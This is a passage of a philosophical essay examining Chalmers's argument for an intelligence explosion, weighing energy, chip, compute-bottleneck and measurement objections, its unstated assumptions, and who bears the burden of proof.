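Or perhaps the chips already do as much computation per joule as physics allows, and the power supply can run only a hundred thousand of them. No change of law or building programme could make the chips more efficient. But *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) describes computation as proportional to energy multiplied by efficiency, so a laboratory that cannot improve its chips can still look for more electricity. Premise 3 is false only if AI++ would need more computation, even with the best possible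 algorithm, than the greatest obtainable supply of energy could provide at the greatest possible efficiency.

| Why the chips are missing | Verdict | Only a delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Motivational defeater | Yes, if the controls end or buyers get round them |
| Factories take years to build even when all goes well | Harmless if the waits add up to decades; contradicts the time clause if they add up to centuries | Yes |
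| Physical limit on computation per unit of energy | Denies premise 3 if no obtainable amount of energy makes up for it | No |

### Six ceilings

Ord lists six ceilings at which an intelligence explosion might level off. He warns that people often assume an explosion would continue up to the limits of intelligence itself, when it might stop far below them. How each ceiling affects the premises depends on its height and on whether willing designers could get past it.

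The highest limit is that of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was unbalanced against it, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. More hardware would not help, so this is a structural obstacle in the strictest sense. But it refutes premise 3 only if the best possible reasoner would surpass us by less than we surpass mice, and the unpredictability of systems like the weather is no reason to think so.

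There may also be a limit to how much intelligence one can get from a given amount of resources. Ord points out that our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expansion beyond it would be slow. If AI++ needed the energy of a whole galaxy, it would arrive far too late, contradicting the time clause, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross ours. If the energy of one star is enough, this limit doesn't undermine the argument.

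Two of the ceilings apply to particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below what is possible with the same computing power. Designers who reach either ceiling can look for a different technology. If they find one within decades, the ceiling has only delayed them. If no system in the chain can find one, premise 3 is false. If they could find one but don't try, perhaps because their employers have spent a fortune on silicon factories, the obstacle is a motivational defeater.

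A lack of training data is harder to classify. Ord imagines a very intelligent system that cannot learn certain skills because the data leave out what people know but can't put into words, or what depends on context. This is a correlation obstacle. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models already work around this shortage by learning from which of their own attempts succeed. In biology, they may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments, so the objection there is about time. If a hospital has the data developers need but privacy law prevents it from sharing them, the law is a defeater.

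The last item on the list is a stall caused by limitations of the AI that starts the process. If nobody could have built a better starting AI, the stall counts as a denial of premise 3. But Chalmers can restrict his argument to one class of systems, so the failure of a single line of machines would not refute it.

Ord separates all of these from limits on the speed of growth, which can contradict only the time clause. For example, if intelligence could never grow by more than its starting amount each year, a hundredfold increase would take at least 99 years.

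### Are humans already near the top?

A ceiling at human level would make premise 2 false, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought is near the limits set by physics and computation. He adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper bound.

The objection is more plausible if it concerns what a brain can do with its resources. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, and evolution may have come close to the best use of that power and space. But machines can use more of both. A 1.2-gigawatt data centre, an example that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses, draws as much power as 60 million brains. A human-level limit on intelligence *per watt* would therefore not undermine premise 2 if extra power can produce more intelligence, not just more speed or more copies.

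That proviso matters for the recent evidence. AI's results in mathematics are a problem for the view that the ceiling is at human level. A defender of the ceiling can reply that the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did about a hundred years of work between them, so their success might be due to their numbers and speed rather than to ability beyond ours. But this reply makes the ceiling matter less, because enough human-level machines could still transform science.

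### Bottlenecks and the supply of energy

Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow recursive self-improvement. His illustration, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, is an algorithm with many components. If nine-tenths of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest cannot speed up, the whole becomes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*s*)

times as fast. With *s* = 100 the gain is about 9, and no value of *s* brings it to 10.

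This is a strong argument against research becoming thousands of times faster, but a weaker one against premise 3. If human researchers needed five years per generation, 49 generations would take them 245 years, and machines working nearly ten times as fast would need about 25. If half of the work could not be sped up, the machines would always be less than twice as fast and would need more than 120 years. So whether the bottleneck conflicts with the time clause depends on its size.

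The same applies to the hardware bottlenecks that Thorstad describes, such as mining materials, building plants and generating power. He says it is implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He is surely right, but Chalmers allows decades. Thorstad also suggests that search algorithms and neural networks, which people have studied for a long time, may be near their best achievable performance. That would be a structural obstacle if nothing better could replace them, but he offers it only as a possibility.

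Thorstad distinguishes two kinds of physical constraint, resources and laws of physics, and uses both to explain why Moore's law is ending. Packing more transistors into a chip requires more energy, and with current technology a circuit can take only so much energy without overheating. New factories cost billions of dollars. Transistors have also shrunk to about ten times the width of an atom, where quantum effects start to interfere.

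The width of an atom puts a firm limit on how small transistors can get, but companies can also make more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's computing capacity for AI is growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. Under Moore's law, each doubling took two years at best. Thorstad accepts that people may find ways around existing constraints, and he expects growth to slow while they look. That slowdown would cast doubt on premise 3 only if it lasted for generations.

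Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop for lack of resources such as energy, and that this one might too. But he thinks it likely that foreseeable supplies will be enough "for many generations of AI+", and that AI+ systems will find new ones. He gives no figures to support this.

Suppose the first AI+ trains its successor in a 1.2-gigawatt data centre, and each generation needs twice as much computation as the last. If chips never became more efficient, after ten doublings training would take roughly a third of the electricity the world now generates. After 27 doublings, it would take nearly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, the machines would by then be about 13 times as intelligent as at the start, far short of a hundredfold increase.

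Suppose each generation also gets 40% more computation out of every joule. Power use then grows by about 43% per generation, and the sunlight reaching the Earth could power all 49 generations. But efficiency would have to rise about 14-million-fold in total, which may not be physically possible. Better algorithms might instead keep the required computation constant, and then energy would never run short. So whether supplies are enough for "many generations" depends almost entirely on how the requirements grow, and Chalmers doesn't say how they grow.

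The distinction also matters more than his classification implies. If every energy shortage is a situational defeater, his conclusion holds however little energy there is, and his optimism about supplies bears only on whether a singularity will actually happen. But if capacity depends on obtainable resources, premise 3 is false if a chain exhausts the energy within reach in peacetime and with everyone willing. His optimism then helps support the premise. An embargo that cuts off a plentiful supply is a defeater on either reading.

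### Can research labour replace computers?

Machines that do research might make up for missing computers by thinking harder about each experiment. To measure how far this is possible, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and research compute, the computing power used in experiments. σ is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

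The estimate rests on a standard formula for how compute *K* and labour *L* combine into research effort:

*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. If compute and labour have equal weights and start at one unit each, multiplying labour by 100 without adding compute raises research effort about 30-fold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, the same increase does not quite double research effort, and adding more labour never will.

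This matters because an explosion driven by software alone adds labour while the computers stay the same. With σ above 1, progress can accelerate as long as the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With σ below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. Progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, but then a constant number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

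They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job postings, and the price of compute from chip rental prices. Then they looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

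In the baseline model, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. In the alternative model, which counts experiments near the scale of the largest current models instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that labour and large experiments are nearly perfect complements.

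The two models disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose wages double, the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth, and the largest models need a hundred times as much compute. Compute is then cheaper relative to staff, but an experiment at the largest scale costs ten times as much as before. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute over the period. They were switching to the cheaper input if they wanted compute itself. But if they wanted large experiments, they were spending a growing share on an input whose price was rising faster than wages, as one would expect if they could not do without it.

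Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with parts of the data left out or calculated differently, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. But calculating the price of compute differently lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. With only the data from 2020 onwards, the baseline estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. The alternative model gives an estimate near or below zero in every check.

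That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on an assumption about research compute. Nobody had figures for it, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship the alternative model is supposed to measure. They warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may not count the same things, and an error in the ratio's level would not matter if the ratio were constant, but such a large disagreement gives little reason to trust that it was.

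Later work has not settled the question. Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and others, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they may learn to do it better.

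Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran simulations with the stock of computers and the number of human researchers held fixed. He found an explosion in 49% of them, but says this is not the probability of an explosion. He takes his value of σ, which measures how well some research tasks can stand in for others, from an earlier model of automation, where it is 0.61. In his model, progress can accelerate even when tasks are complements, if AI keeps taking over more of them. He leaves out the compute that experiments need, so his result cannot be used to choose between the two estimates of 2025.

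If the near-zero estimate is right after all, machines with a fixed stock of computers would soon stop gaining much from extra research labour, and an explosion driven by software alone would stall. This would not refute premise 3, which allows people and machines to build more computers. The chain would have to wait for hardware, and the objection would become one about how long it takes to build factories and power stations.

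### Chips and power in 2026

According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2012. If that continued until 2035, the largest run would need roughly 80,000 times as much computation as in 2026. Something will probably slow this growth, and what slows it determines whether it counts as a defeater or a denied premise.

Some obstacles are plainly matters of choice. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and that projects cancelled over the last three years were worth $85 billion. These data centres could have been built if their neighbours had wanted them, so the opposition is a motivational defeater, though perhaps only a local one, since a company can build elsewhere.

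Money is a less clear case. If investors lose confidence and stop paying for chips, that is a lack of motivation. But spending on computers cannot grow faster than the economy forever, and Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that AI research will "run out of GDP". Even a society that wanted AI++ above all else could not spend more than it produces. If its whole output were too small, premise 3 would be false, at least until the economy grew. More capable AI might speed up that growth and make more computers affordable, so the limit is hard to predict.

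## Which assumptions do the premises leave unstated?

Premise 3 of Chalmers's argument may depend on how much energy there is, though energy appears in none of the argument's four lines. The premises also depend on several other unstated assumptions. One way to find them is to delete an assumption and see whether the conclusion still follows.

### From "can" to "will"

All three premises rely on the assumption that capable systems act on their capacities unless something stops them. The supporting arguments show only that people or machines will be able to take each step, so the assumption is needed to conclude that they will take it. Without it, the premises don't connect, because the argument for premise 1 shows only that there could be AI, while premise 2 begins "if there is AI". We can then conclude at most that people will be able to start a chain of steps that could reach AI++.

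Chalmers treats the assumption as true by definition, which means that "absent defeaters" has to exclude more than obstacles. A lack of motivation also counts as a defeater, so the condition is met only if somebody wants to take each step.

Suppose people could build a pyramid out of a million bathtubs, and no law or war prevents it, but nobody wants one. Chalmers's definition counts this lack of motivation as a defeater, so it is true that absent defeaters there will be such a pyramid. The same is true of anything else within our power, so the qualification "absent defeaters" cannot be what makes his conclusion interesting. AI differs from the pyramid because people want to build it. Ord notes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors. That is evidence about motivation, which none of the premises contains.

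A system can also use only part of its capacity. Suppose each machine could build a successor 10% better than itself but cautiously builds one only 2% better. If the strict proportionality thesis holds, improvement slows but doesn't stop, because each successor could still build something at least 10% better than itself. A hundredfold gain then takes 233 generations instead of 49.

If the machines grew more cautious with each generation, so that the gains were 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, the chain would level off about 4% above its starting point. This would look like diminishing returns to an outside observer, even though every machine could have done much better. The obstacle would therefore be a motivational defeater, and premise 3 could still be true.

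### Two routes to AI

Chalmers introduces premise 2 by observing that computer products generally become obsolete soon after they appear, and he expects the same of AI. His more careful argument depends on a single claim, that if there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it. The other steps follow from the definition of an extendible method as one that is easy to improve.

Without this claim, the method that produces human-level AI might not be one we can improve to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction may have the same limit, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex would not turn our babies into geniuses.

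Brain emulation, his main route to premise 1, may be a dead end of the same kind. Someone could therefore accept the emulation argument, doubt that learning or artificial evolution will ever produce AI, and have no reason yet to believe premise 2. The premises would still be consistent, but the argument for premise 2 would not apply to the route that supports premise 1.

To repair the claim, Chalmers weakens it to say that either an extendible method will produce AI directly, or the method that produces AI will soon lead to an extendible one. He finds both plausible. He supports the direct route by arguing that if AI is possible at all, it should be possible through learning or evolution. But that doesn't show which method will come first, and the doubts about evolution that he accepted in 2012 apply here too.

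For the indirect route, he suggests that emulated brains could work on the problem at high speed or in large groups. Researchers could also modify the emulations, or study them to learn how brains work.

Suppose a team of emulated researchers thinks 100 times as fast as the people it copies. In ten years, the team does a thousand years of thinking. If human researchers would have needed a thousand years to find an extendible method, the emulations find it quickly enough to satisfy "soon after". But if people could never find such a method, copies of them won't either. The emulations' speed therefore helps with the deadline, but the repair still assumes that minds like ours can find the method.

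Modifying the emulations looks more promising, because premise 2 requires so little. A laboratory could start by copying one of the most intelligent people alive. Making the copy slightly more intelligent than everyone else would produce an AI+.

Thorstad discusses improvements to emulations in response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to think they would be powerful and sustained enough to produce superintelligence, which is a doubt about premise 3. For premise 2, the trouble with his two examples is that neither makes any single emulation more intelligent. Simplifying the neural model makes an emulation faster, and copying more people increases the number of emulations.

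The mismatch between the premises matters less now than it did in 2010, because today's leading systems come from machine learning, which Chalmers considers likely to be extendible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

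Developers have evidently kept extending the method. This doesn't prove premise 2, since a method can be easy to improve up to some level and hard to improve beyond it. But AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that the method extends past the level of the best humans in at least one subject.

### What does "10% more intelligent" mean?

The argument for premise 3 needs a scale of intelligence, which requires deciding what the scale measures. Ord mentions the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On this view, a machine that outperforms its predecessor only because it had ten times as much training data isn't necessarily more intelligent. People who agree about everything a chain of machines can do could therefore still disagree about whether intelligence is rising along the chain.

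The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so the conclusion would still matter. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't give a way to quantify what we care about.

Chalmers needs intelligence to be measurable in ratios, so that each machine can be at least 10% more intelligent than the last and AI++ can be, say, 100 times the human level. Ranking the machines is not enough, because each could be more intelligent than the last while the gains shrink and the chain never gets far.

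The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built shows how hard it is to justify such ratios. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves their model's fit to the data unchanged. GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 on the published figures, but only 9% above it if 10 is added to every value. Neither percentage is more correct, so "10% more intelligent" means nothing on this scale. One can still compare differences, such as whether one improvement was half as large as another.

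METR's time horizons can be compared as ratios, since a task that takes a person two hours is twice as long as one that takes an hour. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts them with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method to combine many benchmarks. The index is harder to interpret because it isn't tied to an outside quantity such as hours of work.

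Ho and colleagues also estimated how the two kinds of measure are related. If *C* is a model's capability score, then

time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

Adding 0.55 to *C* therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. As with chess ratings, a steady rise in *C* corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

A change of scale can also make Chalmers's argument fail, as he concedes. Suppose that successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each is ten times as intelligent as the last, as the proportionality thesis would lead us to expect. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains fall from 100% to 50% to 33%. The thesis is now false, although the machines have not changed, so its failure on one scale does not show that progress will stop.

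Chalmers needs only one suitable scale, but that scale has to make the proportionality thesis true and also make a hundredfold increase amount to AI++. It is easy to find a scale that does only one of these. Suppose each generation of machines halves the distance to an intelligence limit of 2, going from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. If we define a machine's score as 1 divided by its distance from the limit, the scores are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After seven generations the score is 128, but the latest machine is still less than twice as intelligent as the first.

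Thorstad similarly requires anyone who claims that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent to say what they mean by intelligence. They must also explain why gains in intelligence in that sense should bring proportionate gains in design ability, and why machines with much more of it should have extraordinary powers.

Chalmers allows only measures of intelligence that fit our intuitive judgements, which excludes the trick with the limit of 2. But intuition is a poor guide to the size of the ratios. Few people have a firm view on whether the most intelligent human is 100 or 10,000 times as intelligent as a mouse, and that difference alone would nearly double the number of generations needed.

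### Limiting the machines and the steps

When Chalmers restricts the proportionality thesis to one class of systems, he defines the class by a property φ, which might be a particular kind of architecture. He requires that a machine with φ can always create a significantly more intelligent machine that also has φ, and that we can create an AI+ with φ. If he also limits the chain to 100 generations, a gain of about 4.7% per generation is enough for a hundredfold increase.

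These restrictions make the thesis easier to believe, but they add the assumption that successors can inherit φ. Suppose φ is the property of being a neural network, and neural networks can design better machines only by using a different architecture. Their successors would then lack φ, so the restricted thesis would not apply to them, and the chain might end after one generation.

Some definitions of φ also make the restriction useless. Suppose φ is the ability to start a chain of successors that reaches AI++. We should then expect machines with φ to be able to create successors with φ, at least until they reach AI++. But whether we can build a machine with φ is as uncertain as the original conclusion. The restriction is useful only if we can recognize machines with φ without already knowing how far their successors will get.

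### Is it the thinking that takes so long?

None of this supports the time clause in premise 3, for which Chalmers relies on the faster hardware that AI+ will run on. Even with such hardware, the clause needs two further assumptions. One is that fast hardware means fast thinking. If a chip performed each operation a million times as fast as a neuron, but the AI+ needed two million times as many successive operations to complete a thought, the AI+ would think half as fast as a person.

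The other unstated assumption is that thinking takes up most of the time between generations of AI, although experiments and training runs may well take longer. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem quickly, which suggests that machines can be very fast at finding proofs. This is weaker evidence that they can design AI quickly, because a training method has to be tried even when there is a good argument that it will work.

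### The argument without "intelligence"

People tend to assume that a more intelligent machine is also better at designing machines and at the other things they care about. Chalmers's second version of the argument replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. This separates three assumptions that are easy to confuse: that we can create a system with more G than we have, that G amplifies itself from there, and that a high enough level of G brings a high level of H.

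Self-amplification has to meet a stricter standard than the link between G and H. G *strictly tracks* another quantity H if, whenever system *a* has more G than system *b*,

H(*a*)/H(*b*) ≥ G(*a*)/G(*b*)

G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. Chalmers requires strict tracking between G and the ability to create systems with G, since otherwise the chain might slow down. He requires only loose tracking between G and H, the capacity we care about, so H may lag behind G. In his example, a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. If G grows 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 it would take if H grew as fast as G.

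Even loose tracking requires more than H continuing to rise. If H equals 1 − 1/G, for example, every increase in G raises H, but H never reaches 1. Some abilities have a low ceiling however much G grows. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will be vastly better at it.

This version drops the assumption that intelligence is a single thing, but it keeps the step from "can" to "will" and the problem of scale. By Chalmers's definition, a function measures a capacity if it assigns higher numbers to more capable systems. The logarithm of G therefore measures the same capacity as G (as long as the logarithm stays positive), but tracking depends on ratios, which the logarithm changes. Chalmers mentions in parentheses that one might also require degrees of G to match degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". The argument depends on that requirement,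 but he doesn't say how to meet it.

### When one ability grows alone

Ord describes how a correlation obstacle might arise, in which G grows explosively but the capacities we care about do not keep up. An AI's computational efficiency could grow without limit while a broader measure of its abilities stayed bounded. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers and training rewards the correct ones. Where no program can cleanly judge the quality of an answer, extra computing power might not help much. Ord concludes that even unlimited growth in efficiency need not produce a system more capable than humans in every area.

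The evidence so far suggests that abilities mostly rise together. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability score, and on benchmarks with more than 40 results these scores explained about 81% of the variation on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, while Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that different companies optimize their models for different things.

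However, abilities may have risen together because developers worked on all of them at once, with more computing power each year. We can't infer from their rising together what would happen if a machine concentrated on improving its successor's programming, and we can infer little about abilities that are hard to test, such as peacemaking.

Chalmers replies that the correlation only has to hold within one type of system. He also replies that G need only correlate with the ability to create systems that have H, but this works only if the designers choose to use that ability. So an apparent correlation obstacle may be a defeater. Suppose the machines become superb programmers but remain poor diplomats. The obstacle is motivational if they could have designed superb diplomats but never wanted to, whereas the correlation has failed if they could not have done so however hard they tried.

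If the correlation fails, the effect on the original four-line argument depends on what "intelligence" means. If the word covers a wide range of abilities, an explosion in programming ability alone would not produce AI++, and premise 3 would be false. If it means little more than programming skill, premise 3 could be true, but the conclusion would be much less important. A defender cannot use the narrow meaning to support the premise and then the broad one to explain why the conclusion matters.

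### The teaching explosion as a check

The superteacher parody has the same valid form as Good's argument, so anyone who rejects its conclusion, a teaching explosion, has to reject at least one of its assumptions. Adding "absent defeaters" doesn't make that conclusion plausible, because teachers already train other teachers in peacetime and with public money, and nobody thinks that only wars and bans have prevented a teaching explosion. So neither the argument's form nor that qualification can make an intelligence explosion plausible.

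The parody fails on several of the assumptions identified so far, though not on motivation. When Chalmers doubts that we can produce a superteacher, he in effect doubts that teacher training is an extendible method. His other doubt is about the proportionality thesis. Restricting the thesis to a class of systems doesn't help, because all the pupils have human brains. Even if every generation improved by 10%, at 20 years per generation a hundredfold improvement would take 980 years. The correlation assumption is doubtful too, since someone who is excellent at training teachers may be no better than average at teaching children to read.

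AI may well do better on each of these points, but defenders of the singularity argument have to show this separately.

### Does the argument hide its assumptions?

Chalmers says he formalized the argument to show "just what opponents need to deny" and what denying it would commit them to. A critic could still complain that the four-line format makes a speculative forecast look like a proof.

It is mostly unfair to accuse Chalmers's article of hiding its assumptions. He states that the argument assumes intelligence can be compared between systems, and he works out a version that tries to do without this assumption. He also points out the gap between emulation and AI+, concedes that the choice of scale matters, and calls the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in his argument for premise 3.

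The charge is fairer against the four lines on their own, and a reader may well see them that way. They mention neither motivation nor faster hardware. Chalmers discusses motivational defeaters at some length later in the article, but he supports "soon after" with a single sentence about faster hardware and doesn't consider there whether thinking is what takes the time. A reader who knows only the premises could easily mistake "absent defeaters" for a minor qualification and "soon after" for a consequence of Good's reasoning.

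In 2012, Chalmers judged that he had only partly succeeded in getting opponents to say what they reject. Of the seven commentators he counted as wholehearted sceptics, three engaged with his arguments in detail and four did not really engage with them. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Although the argument's steps were set out, even McDermott, who did engage in detail, attacked the wrong one, because he took extendible methods to be part of the case for premise 3, where they play no role.

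Thorstad's later criticism is closer to what Chalmers had hoped for. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects instead to the growth assumptions, including the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers had already separated from the rest.

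## Who has to prove what once an objection is sorted?

The burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim or else drop it. Generally, anyone who asserts a premise has to support it, while the opponent has to raise any exception and show that it applies. Suppose a critic predicts that governments will ban research on AI+. If the ban is classified as a defeater, it seems that the critic has to show that a ban is coming, and Chalmers doesn't have to show that it isn't. Whether the critic really has that burden depends on whether the conclusion at issue includes the words "absent defeaters".

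### Elements, defences and exceptions

American courts apply this rule to statutes that contain exemptions. One statute prohibits certain transactions between retirement plans and the companies that provide services to them, but a different part of it exempts transactions that are reasonably priced. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cunningham v. Cornell University*, the Supreme Court held unanimously in April 2025 that a plaintiff only has to allege the elements of the prohibition, and that the defendant has to plead and prove an exemption. SCOTUSblog also reports that Justice Sotomayor relied on the rule that the burden of proving an exemption generally rests on "one who claims its benefits".

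The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described a similar pattern in ordinary reasoning. In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda, and people born there are generally British subjects. So presumably Harry is one, unless, say, he has become an American citizen. Someone who draws this conclusion doesn't first have to rule out everything that could have changed Harry's nationality.

Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, built a formal model of such arguments. It assigns the burden separately for each thing an argument relies on:

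- **Ordinary premises** need support from the person making the argument, even if nobody has questioned them.
- **Assumptions** stand until somebody questions them. After that, the person making the argument has to support them.
- **Exceptions** count as absent until the other side produces evidence for them.

In Chalmers's argument, the proportionality thesis is an ordinary premise, and a ban looks like an exception. The idea that we can compare the intelligence of very different systems is more like an assumption, since he takes it for granted until he considers readers who doubt it.

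One side may have to produce evidence for an exception while the other has to persuade people that the exception doesn't apply. Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with a murder trial in California. The prosecution has to show that the defendant killed with malice. The defence has to produce some evidence of self-defence, such as a witness who says the victim attacked with a knife. Once it has done so, the prosecution has to persuade the jury that the killing was not self-defence. If the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, the defendant wins. In a civil suit over the same killing, the defendant would have to prove self-defence, and evenly balanced evidence would not be enough.

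Gordon and colleagues treat the choice between an assumption and an exception as a matter of policy. One reasonable policy is to place the burden of proof on the side with better access to the evidence. Finding one occasion on which an expert was unreliable is easier than proving there has never been one, so they let the opponent raise unreliability as an exception. Similarly, pointing to a bill that would ban AI+ is easier than proving that no government will ever pass one. But for diminishing returns, AI companies may have the best evidence, since they know how much their models have helped to build later ones. If such a company predicts an intelligence explosion, it seems fair to ask it for that evidence.

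The capacity test doesn't settle the burden of proof by itself. We can use it to classify a ban as a defeater, but we still have to decide who should argue that a ban will or won't happen.

### What the proponent can grant

Unlike Toulmin's exceptions, Chalmers's defeaters are part of the conclusion. In Toulmin's example, we have to withdraw the conclusion that Harry is British if he has become an American citizen. Chalmers can keep his conclusion even if a ban is coming, because it is only about what will happen absent defeaters. Similarly, if Toulmin had concluded that Harry is British *unless he has changed his nationality*, proving that Harry has changed it would be no objection.

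Chalmers could grant Prinz's suggestion that weapons or disease might wipe us out first without giving up his conclusion, which is only that there will be AI++ absent defeaters. As long as he asserts no more than that, neither side has to prove anything about defeaters. Who has the burden of proof becomes a question when somebody drops that condition and predicts that there will be AI++.

At that point, we could follow the civil model and require critics to persuade us that a ban is coming. Under the criminal model, critics would only have to give some reason to expect a ban, such as growing support for one in parliament, and the forecaster would then have to persuade us that the ban will fail. The criminal model seems fairer here because a forecaster makes a claim about what will happen, and a ban that is as likely as not halves the chance of AI++ even if nobody can prove that it is coming.

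A proponent of the hedged conclusion can grant any defeater without giving up the conclusion, and so is tempted to classify awkward objections as defeaters. This is easiest with resource shortages, because Chalmers himself calls the line between defeaters and denied premises blurry there. A proponent might treat an energy shortage as a reason against premise 3 while energy looks plentiful, and as only a defeater once it looks scarce. To prevent this, both sides should agree on how to classify the shortage before they argue about how likely it is.

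### Chalmers's own allocation

Chalmers addresses defeaters rather than using the hedge to avoid them. At the end of his discussion of obstacles, he gives each side of the debate a task. Opponents of the thesis that there will be an intelligence explosion have to make clear where they think the case for it fails, for example by naming a particular structural obstacle, a correlation obstacle, or a situational or motivational defeater. Proponents have to argue that there will be no such obstacles or defeaters.

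The thesis at issue makes no exception for defeaters, so a proponent can't just grant one and move on. In the terms of the Carneades model, the absence of defeaters is an ordinary premise of the forecast. Proponents therefore have a heavier burden than a plaintiff has in court. Taken literally, the burden may be too heavy, since nobody can examine every possible war and law. A more practical version would require proponents to answer the objections for which critics have given some evidence, and to leave room in their forecast for obstacles nobody has thought of.

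Chalmers makes only a start on this. He says it is "far from obvious that there will be defeaters", which is not an argument that there won't be any. But he doesn't forecast a singularity either, and concludes only that we should take the hypothesis very seriously.

Vernor Vinge did argue that motivational defeaters would fail. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his view that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build them. This claim concerns what people will want, so it is the kind of evidence that a forecast needs and the hedged argument doesn't.

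Fisher and Severini distinguish writers such as Vinge and Kurzweil, who regard a radical transformation by AI as inevitable, from writers such as Nick Bostrom, who regard it as likely. They emphasize that inevitability is a demanding claim. To show that AI++ is inevitable, one would have to rule out every structural obstacle and every defeater, whereas to show that it is likely, one only has to show that probably none of them will stop it.

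### How extraordinary is the claim?

Thorstad places most of the burden of proof on proponents. They claim that machine intelligence will grow exponentially, or faster, until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice. Thorstad calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it should have a low prior probability, before we consider the specific evidence for it. He says it is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible, or to offer a few suggestive considerations. He thinks we should give the claim little credence until proponents supply "many excellent reasons" for it.

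The lower a claim's prior probability, the stronger the reasons for it have to be. By Bayes's rule, the odds of a claim after seeing the evidence are its prior odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Raising a claim from 1% to 50% requires evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true. Raising it from 20% to 50% requires evidence that is four times as likely. Thorstad doesn't put a number on his prior, so we can't calculate how much evidence would satisfy him.

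Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), considers several priors for the related claim that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress is likely to arrive this century and could make it the most important century in history. One prior assumes that humanity's future will be as long as its past. That gives between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so the prior probability that ours is the most important is at most 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky replies that our century has many unusual features. For example, we live very near the beginning of computing, and the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

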